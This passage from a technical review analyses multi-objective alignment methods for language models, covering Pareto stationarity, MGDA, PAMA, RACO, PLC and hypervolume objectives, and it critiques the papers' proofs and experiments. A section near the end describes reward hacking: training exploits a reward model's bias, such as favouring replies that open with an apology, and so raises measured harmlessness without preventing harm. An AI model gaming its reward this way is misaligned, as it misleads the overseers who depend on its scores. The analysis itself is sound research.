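According to a third theorem, the equilibrium for J objectives maximises the user's weighted sum minus J times the KL penalty, minus a further penalty for making any token much rarer than before. With τ = 0.1, two objectives would give an effective penalty of 0.2 and six would give 0.6, which is plausible if each objective leaves it to the others to incur the penalty. However, in the proof of uniqueness, the equilibrium maximises a sum that counts the KL penalty only once. The two formulas generally give different policies when there is more than one objective, so at least one of them needs correcting.

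Under either formula, the policy that the game produces maximises a weighted sum with penalties, although Chen and colleagues present the game as an alternative to combining the objectives. Like any KL-penalised policy, it can therefore fall inside the frontier of average rewards. The theorems also cover only one token at a time, and choosing the best next token may not produce the best whole reply.

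In tests on helpfulness and harmlessness with Alpaca-7B, CAGE's results dominated a region more than twice as large as multi-objective decoding's (261 against 114). With humour as a third objective, CAGE led GenARM, another decoding method, by only 7.26 to 7.17, and it did worse than GenARM when only harmlessness and humour counted. CAGE may also have steered the model harder than these methods, since it divides its incentives by 0.1. Comparing the methods at equal distance from the frozen model would show how much of the gain comes from the game.

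## Do training methods for language models reach the frontier?

Most of the guarantees so far depend on a learner that can find the best policy for any given weights. Language models are trained by gradient training, which makes many small changes to the network's parameters, and nobody has proved that this finds the best policy for a large network. Training methods designed for several objectives are usually guaranteed only to end at a Pareto stationary point.

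The earlier results rely on convexity, which is lost when training a network. If we could adjust the probability of every reply freely, the average rewards would be linear functions of those probabilities, and a policy that no small change could improve would be the best overall. In a network, the same parameters determine the replies to every prompt, and the average rewards can rise and fall many times as the parameters change. Gradient training uses only the slope at the current parameters, so it can stop at a local maximum that is worse than the best policy the network can represent.

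### When no small change improves every objective

Let g_i be the gradient of objective J_i, the vector of its slopes with respect to each parameter. A small change d to the parameters changes J_i by about g_i · d. The parameters are Pareto stationary if no d makes g_i · d positive for every objective.

Equivalently, Σ_i c_i g_i = 0 for some non-negative weights c_i that sum to one. If such weights exist, the weighted sum of the changes is zero in every direction, so the changes cannot all be positive. Otherwise, a hyperplane separates zero from all the weighted averages of the gradients, and moving perpendicular to it improves every objective.

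The best-known way to find such a direction is the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, or MGDA. It makes the smallest improvement as large as possible, with a penalty on long steps:

max over d of [min_i g_i · d − ½|d|²].

The smallest improvement equals the smallest weighted average of the improvements, and the minimax theorem lets us choose the weights first. For fixed weights c, the best direction is d = Σ_i c_i g_i, and the bracket then equals ½|Σ_i c_i g_i|². MGDA therefore picks the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible, which is why people call this the minimum-norm step. With two objectives, the weight on the first is

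c = (g_2 − g_1) · g_2 / |g_1 − g_2|²,

or the nearest value between 0 and 1.

Suppose the two objectives have gradients (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1). The formula gives c = 1.75 / 3.25, or about 0.54, and the step is about (0.31, 0.46). Both objectives improve at the same rate, about 0.31. With user weights of (0.8, 0.2), the weighted gradient would be (0.7, 0.2), which improves the first objective at a rate of 0.70 and worsens the second at a rate of 0.15.

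MGDA computes its weights from the gradients, without regard to the user's preferences. The weights also depend on the units of each reward. Doubling the second reward lowers its weight from 0.46 to 0.25, because the shortest combination of the gradients puts more weight on the shorter one. If one objective's gradient is almost zero, that objective gets nearly all the weight, and training becomes very slow even if the other objectives could still improve a lot.

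The starting model also affects the final compromise. In the three-reply example, if a model gives only A and B, its two gradients are exact opposites, so MGDA stops immediately. A model that refuses 95% of the time before training therefore still does so afterwards.

### Two points with the same gradients

He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, present a method called PAMA. They write in the abstract that it converges to a point "where no objective can be improved without degrading at least one other". That describes Pareto optimality, but their theorem concerns Pareto stationarity, which they correctly define in the paper as a condition on gradients.

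A Pareto stationary model can be far from the Pareto frontier. Suppose a model has one parameter θ between 0 and 1, a helpfulness of θ and a harmlessness of 0.5 − 0.3 sin(2πθ). As θ rises, harmlessness falls from 0.5 to 0.2 at θ = 0.25, rises to 0.8 at θ = 0.75 and falls back to 0.5. At θ = 0.1, the model scores 0.10 on helpfulness and 0.32 on harmlessness. Raising θ slightly reduces harmlessness and lowering it reduces helpfulness, so the model is Pareto stationary. But at θ = 0.75 it scores 0.75 and 0.80, far better on both.

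At θ = 0.9 the model scores (0.90, 0.68), which is Pareto optimal. The slopes of the two objectives there are 1 and −1.53, the same as at θ = 0.1, so a method that uses only gradients can't distinguish the good compromise from the bad one. The two points differ in curvature. Weights of about (0.60, 0.40) cancel the slopes at both, but the weighted sum has a local minimum at θ = 0.1 and a local maximum at θ = 0.9.

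Training with fixed weights may or may not reach the frontier, depending on the weights. Starting from θ = 0.1, training with weights of (0.7, 0.3) moves the model to θ = 1, where it scores (1, 0.5) and is Pareto optimal. Training with equal weights moves it to θ = 0, where it scores (0, 0.5) and is still dominated.

Stationary points can fail to be optimal largely because of shared parameters. Suppose instead that a model answers a single prompt and has a separate score for each reply, which softmax turns into probabilities. If some weighted sum of the objectives' gradients is zero, every reply has the same weighted reward, so no policy can do better at those weights. Every stationary point is then at least weakly Pareto optimal.

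Even such a model can be almost stationary far from the frontier. If it gives the rambling reply D, which scores (0.2, 0.2), 99.9% of the time and splits the rest between A, B and C, both gradients have a length of only about 0.0004, even though reply C would score 0.25 higher on both objectives. A proof that gradients become small is therefore weak evidence that the model is good.

### PAMA's shortcut

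MGDA needs a separate gradient for every objective. PAMA instead uses advantages, which measure how much better a reply scored than predicted. It sets negative advantages to zero, then chooses the weights c_i that minimise (Σ_i c_i A_i)². This sub-problem is convex and has a closed-form solution. Because none of the advantages is now negative, the weighted sum at the minimum equals the smallest one. For example, if a reply scores 0.8 above prediction on helpfulness and 0.3 above on harmlessness, PAMA reinforces it by 0.3. If the reply scores below prediction on either objective, PAMA doesn't reinforce it.

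Applying this rule to each reply separately can stop training too early. Suppose a model gives A, B and C equally often, so its average score is about 0.48 on both objectives. A scores below average on harmlessness, B on helpfulness and C on both, so PAMA does not update the model. Yet moving probability from C to A and B equally would raise both averages, so this policy is not even Pareto stationary. The convergence proof does not account for this because it leaves out the averages over replies and treats the policy as a single number. The objectives' gradients then all lie along one line, which rules out pairs such as (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1).

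He and Maghsudi estimate that with ten objectives and ten billion parameters, finding the weights takes about 10^12 operations with MGDA and ten with PAMA, but a modern graphics processor performs 10^12 operations in well under a second. Most of MGDA's extra computation and memory use comes from computing and storing a gradient for each objective, which PAMA avoids.

PAMA was tested on models with 125 million, 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table gives the average test rewards for the smallest and largest models. The second number in each cell is a reward for longer replies.

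| Model and first objective | Fixed weights | MGDA variant | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (125M), positive sentiment | 1.62, 1.23 | 1.47, 1.19 | 2.32, 1.42 |
| LLaMA-2 (7B), harmlessness | −0.13, 5.35 | −0.28, 9.08 | 0.44, 3.14 |

With GPT-2, PAMA was clearly better on both objectives. With LLaMA-2, its replies were the most harmless but also the shortest, so no method dominated another, although the abstract says PAMA consistently outperforms the baselines. With the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, PAMA improved both humour and length, while fixed weights mostly produced longer replies. The GPT-2 training curves average eight runs, but those for the two larger models come from one run each. The MGDA variant uses almost the same shortcut as PAMA and keeps the negative advantages, so these results are weak evidence about MGDA itself.

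Lu and colleagues wrote their own version of PAMA, because the code was not public, and used it to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. The models trained this way solved 34% to 38% of the problems, while models trained with fixed weights solved 76% to 84%. Their version may differ from the original, but PAMA's rule could also explain the low scores. If all the replies to a prompt score the same on one objective, the advantage for that objective is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This must happen often in their tests, because every reward is either 0 or 1.

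### Correcting the user's weights

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) present a method called RACO in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*. It uses DPO, which learns from comparisons without fitting a reward model. Each objective has its own comparisons and therefore its own gradient. RACO starts from the user's weights and adjusts the step when the gradients conflict.

RACO first computes the user-weighted gradient, then adds a correction whose length is a fixed fraction s of that gradient's length. The correction is a second mix of the objectives' gradients, chosen to help whichever objective would otherwise do worst. To keep the correction from overriding the user's weights, RACO clips each objective's share of this mix at the user's weight for that objective, then rescales the correction to the length set by s.

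With the gradients (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1), weights of (0.8, 0.2) and s = 0.8, the rates of improvement are:

| Step | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| User's weights only | 0.70 | −0.15 |
| Correction without clipping | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correction with clipping | 0.74 | 0.41 |

Clipping keeps more of the user's priority and still improves both objectives, but it sometimes has no effect. With s = 0.4, for example, the correction consists entirely of the second gradient, so rescaling undoes the clipping.

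Chen and colleagues prove that if the losses are smooth and the steps small enough, any point RACO converges to is stationary for the user's weighted loss, and therefore also Pareto stationary. The smallest squared gradient in the first T steps is at most a constant divided by (1 − s²)T. This result does respect the user's weights, but plain weighted training targets the same kind of point and has a smaller bound. When s = 0.8, RACO's bound is 2.8 times as large. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect RACO to reach a better final compromise, so any advantage has to come from the path training takes.

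The experiments do suggest such an advantage. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1-8B on 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries, with one objective for quality and one for brevity. In 60% of the pairs, annotators had preferred the longer summary. With uneven weights, plain weighted training and a competing method called AMoPO generally improved the objective with more weight but worsened the other, while RACO improved both. This test measured how strongly the models favoured the better of two existing summaries. When judge models scored newly written summaries for quality and faithfulness, RACO again had the best trade-offs.

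The results were less clear on safety questions, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. RACO's win rates against the two baselines ranged from 43% to 79% across versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, and at least six of the 24 comparisons were below 50%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts, which would put the standard error at about 5 points, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

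### Changing the weights during training

Lu and colleagues adjust the balance between objectives during training in response to progress. One of their two methods uses hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area that a set of results dominates above a chosen corner. For example, two models scoring (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8) each dominate a rectangle of area 0.24 above (0, 0), and the rectangles overlap by 0.09, so the pair's hypervolume is 0.39. A single model scoring (0.6, 0.6) has a hypervolume of 0.36. If we move the corner to (0.2, 0.2), the pair's hypervolume falls to 0.11 and the single model's to 0.16, which reverses their order. A percentage gain in hypervolume therefore means little unless we know the corner.

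After each step, the method checks whether the new model adds to the hypervolume of the best models so far. It then multiplies every reward by the same factor, which ranges from 0.5 for no gain to 2 for a large one, so the relative weights don't change. Standard GRPO divides out any common factor, so the method should make no difference there. Lu and colleagues nevertheless report changes with GRPO, such as a rise in accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% in one setting. Unless their version of GRPO skips that division, the rise is probably due to chance.

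Their second method raises the weight of an objective whose gradient is large and points the same way as the others. It multiplies each weight by an exponential of g_i · (g_1 + g_2 + …). For our two gradients these products are 0.5 and 0.75, so weight shifts towards the second objective. Doubling the second reward changes the products to 0 and 4, so the weight shifts faster, whereas MGDA would reduce the second weight. A theorem shows that the ratio between any two weights stays bounded if the step sizes have a finite sum, but it does not guarantee the quality of the policy.

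On the mathematics problems with GRPO, this method averaged 83.6% accuracy with 650 tokens per answer. The best fixed weights reached the same accuracy but used 831 tokens. Rules check the answers, so the gains don't depend on a learned reward model. With another training algorithm, RLOO, accuracy was 82.0%, one percentage point below the best fixed weights, though the answers were shorter. Lu and colleagues also report that on two other models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shortening answers consistently lowered accuracy and their methods helped little. The methods seem to help mainly before the model reaches the frontier, while the objectives can still improve together.

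In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) train five policies at once, sharing most of one network, to maximize hypervolume, the area the policies dominate together. A second copy of a policy adds no area, so this goal encourages variety without anyone choosing weights. On models with 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters, the method dominated both baselines in every test of harmlessness against humour, but in only one of three tests of harmlessness against helpfulness.

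### Comparing replies within a group

Two recent methods change how GRPO compares the replies to a prompt. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward separately, as GDPO does, then multiplies the reward's weight by its standard deviation within the group of replies. This multiplication cancels the normalisation's division by the standard deviation, so the result is the ordinary weighted reward minus its average, divided by the weighted sum of the rewards' standard deviations. GRPO instead divides by the standard deviation of the weighted reward.

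This matters when rewards conflict. With one reply each of A, B and C and equal weights, the weighted rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.45. GRPO magnifies this small difference, giving C an advantage of −1.41, while DVAO gives it −0.08. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for accuracy and a length limit, and report an average accuracy of 42.2% on five mathematics benchmarks with DVAO, compared with 39.0% for the usual weighted reward. On Qwen3-8B the gain was smaller, from 46.3% to 47.5%. DVAO may give steadier training, but rewards with a larger spread still dominate the training signal.

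*GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a method that discards any reply with a positive advantage on one reward and a negative advantage on another. In the paper's tool-use data with two rewards, 23% of the discarded replies contained exactly the right tool calls. Whether the method discards a reply also depends on the other replies the model generated. With groups of four, replacing those other replies changed the decision in 9% of cases.

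GPDPO recovers some of this information by finding pairs in which one reply dominates the other, then trains the model to prefer the better reply. Of the discarded replies, 88% dominated or were dominated by at least one other reply in their group. Training on these pairs requires no weights, but it can't settle a real trade-off. It would teach a model to prefer C to D, but not how to rank A, B and C, because none of those three dominates another.

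### Accepting a loss on one objective

On the curve, a model at θ = 0.1 has to become less harmless before it can reach θ = 0.75. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, designed Pareto-Lenient Consensus, or PLC, to cross dips of this kind. When an action has a negative advantage on one objective but the others have a positive weighted total S, PLC multiplies the negative advantage by

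2 / (1 + e^(S/τ)),

where a smaller τ forgives more.

The multiplier depends on how much the other objectives gain, not on how much this one loses. Suppose an action has an advantage of 0.3 on helpfulness and −5 on harmlessness, with equal weights. An ordinary weighted sum is −2.35, so training discourages the action. With τ = 0.05, PLC counts only 0.5% of the harm and the result is 0.14, so training encourages the action. At τ = 0.5, the result is still −1.62. Tan and colleagues list 0.5 as their setting but recommend values between 0.01 and 0.05 after a test on humour and helpfulness. Those values would be risky for an objective such as harmlessness, where a single bad reply can matter a great deal.

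PLC also has no reliable way to recognise a trap. Tan and colleagues say that a model is trapped if it is at a stationary point of the weighted sum but the other objectives could gain substantially by letting objective k fall. The weighted gradients cancel at any stationary point, so the possible gain equals w_k times the length of g_k. Every real trade-off therefore counts as a trap, including those on the frontier. The test gives the same result at θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.9. Their proof that PLC escapes assumes that the weighted sum curves upwards in the direction of the step, which is true at θ = 0.1 but false at θ = 0.9.

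By a second theorem, the leniency fades and training converges if advantages shrink to zero near the optimum. This condition fails for an even mix of A and B, which is Pareto optimal, because A's advantages there are 0.5 and −0.5 however long we train.

Tan and colleagues used PLC and other methods to train Llama-3.1-8B with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, then had the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 score the replies from 0 to 10. PLC averaged 7.49, compared with 7.03 for GAPO, which builds on MGDA, and 6.49 for RiC, which puts the desired rewards in the prompt. On the BeaverTails safety dataset, PLC's hypervolume was 31.7% larger than RiC's. Tan and colleagues measured hypervolume from a corner set at the worst scores in any of their experiments, so the percentage depends partly on how bad the weakest model was.

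### When the same reward model trains and judges

The harmlessness scores for PAMA, PLC and hypervolume maximisation appear to come from the same public reward model, built on GPT-2. All three papers used it both to train their models and to measure the results. A better measured frontier therefore shows that a method is better at raising those scores, but not that people would find the replies less harmful.

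Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 to the score of any reply that opens with an apology. A method that trains the language model to open every reply this way can raise its whole measured frontier by 0.3 on that objective without preventing any harm. The method with the largest hypervolume may therefore have the least reliable scores.

The harmlessness reward model and DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked some models in opposite orders. On the reward model, one model trained for a single objective scored 1.12 and PLC scored 0.18, but DeepSeek rated PLC higher, at 9.28 against 8.71. GAPO also scored below rewarded soups on the reward model but above them with DeepSeek. A language-model judge has errors of its own, but the training did not optimise against them. Tan and colleagues name overfitting to reward models as a limitation.

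Even if we trust the rewards, we can't tell from these experiments whether a method has reached the frontier, because nobody knows where a large model's frontier is. Researchers compare methods with one another, and the best of them may still be well below the frontier.

We can use the closed form for KL-penalised training to partly check whether a model has reached the optimum. The highest achievable value of weighted reward minus the penalty is the average of β log Z over prompts, which we can estimate from the reference model's replies. With few samples this estimate tends to be too low. A trained model that scores clearly below it has therefore very probably missed the optimum, but one that scores above it may have missed it too.

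### Where the earlier guarantees stop applying

Several of the earlier proofs assume exact optimisation, and small errors can have large effects. With weights of (0.51, 0.49), the best policy in the three-reply example always gives the full answer, with a weighted sum of 0.51. Always refusing gives 0.49, so a training run that comes within 0.02 of the maximum may produce a policy that always refuses. Optimisation errors also affect Projection MOPO. If every new policy falls short by ε in the direction it should improve, the average can settle about ε away from a target that exact optimisation would reach.

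The regret bounds for tasks with several steps also require a small number of states. A language model can handle a very large number because it treats similar texts alike, but the theorems don't cover models that do this, and a stationary point is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

Many of the results treat the rewards as known, or as noisy measurements whose errors average out, but a reward model's errors can be systematic. If the model is wrong by at most b on every reply, the policy with the highest learned reward can be up to 2b worse than the best policy under the true reward. Sublinear regret on the learned reward doesn't remove this loss.

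The guarantees from Blackwell's theorem, TchRL and the basic primal-dual method apply only to an average over many rounds or policies. A single network could in principle imitate the mixture, since it can randomise its replies, but these results don't guarantee that training will produce such a network.
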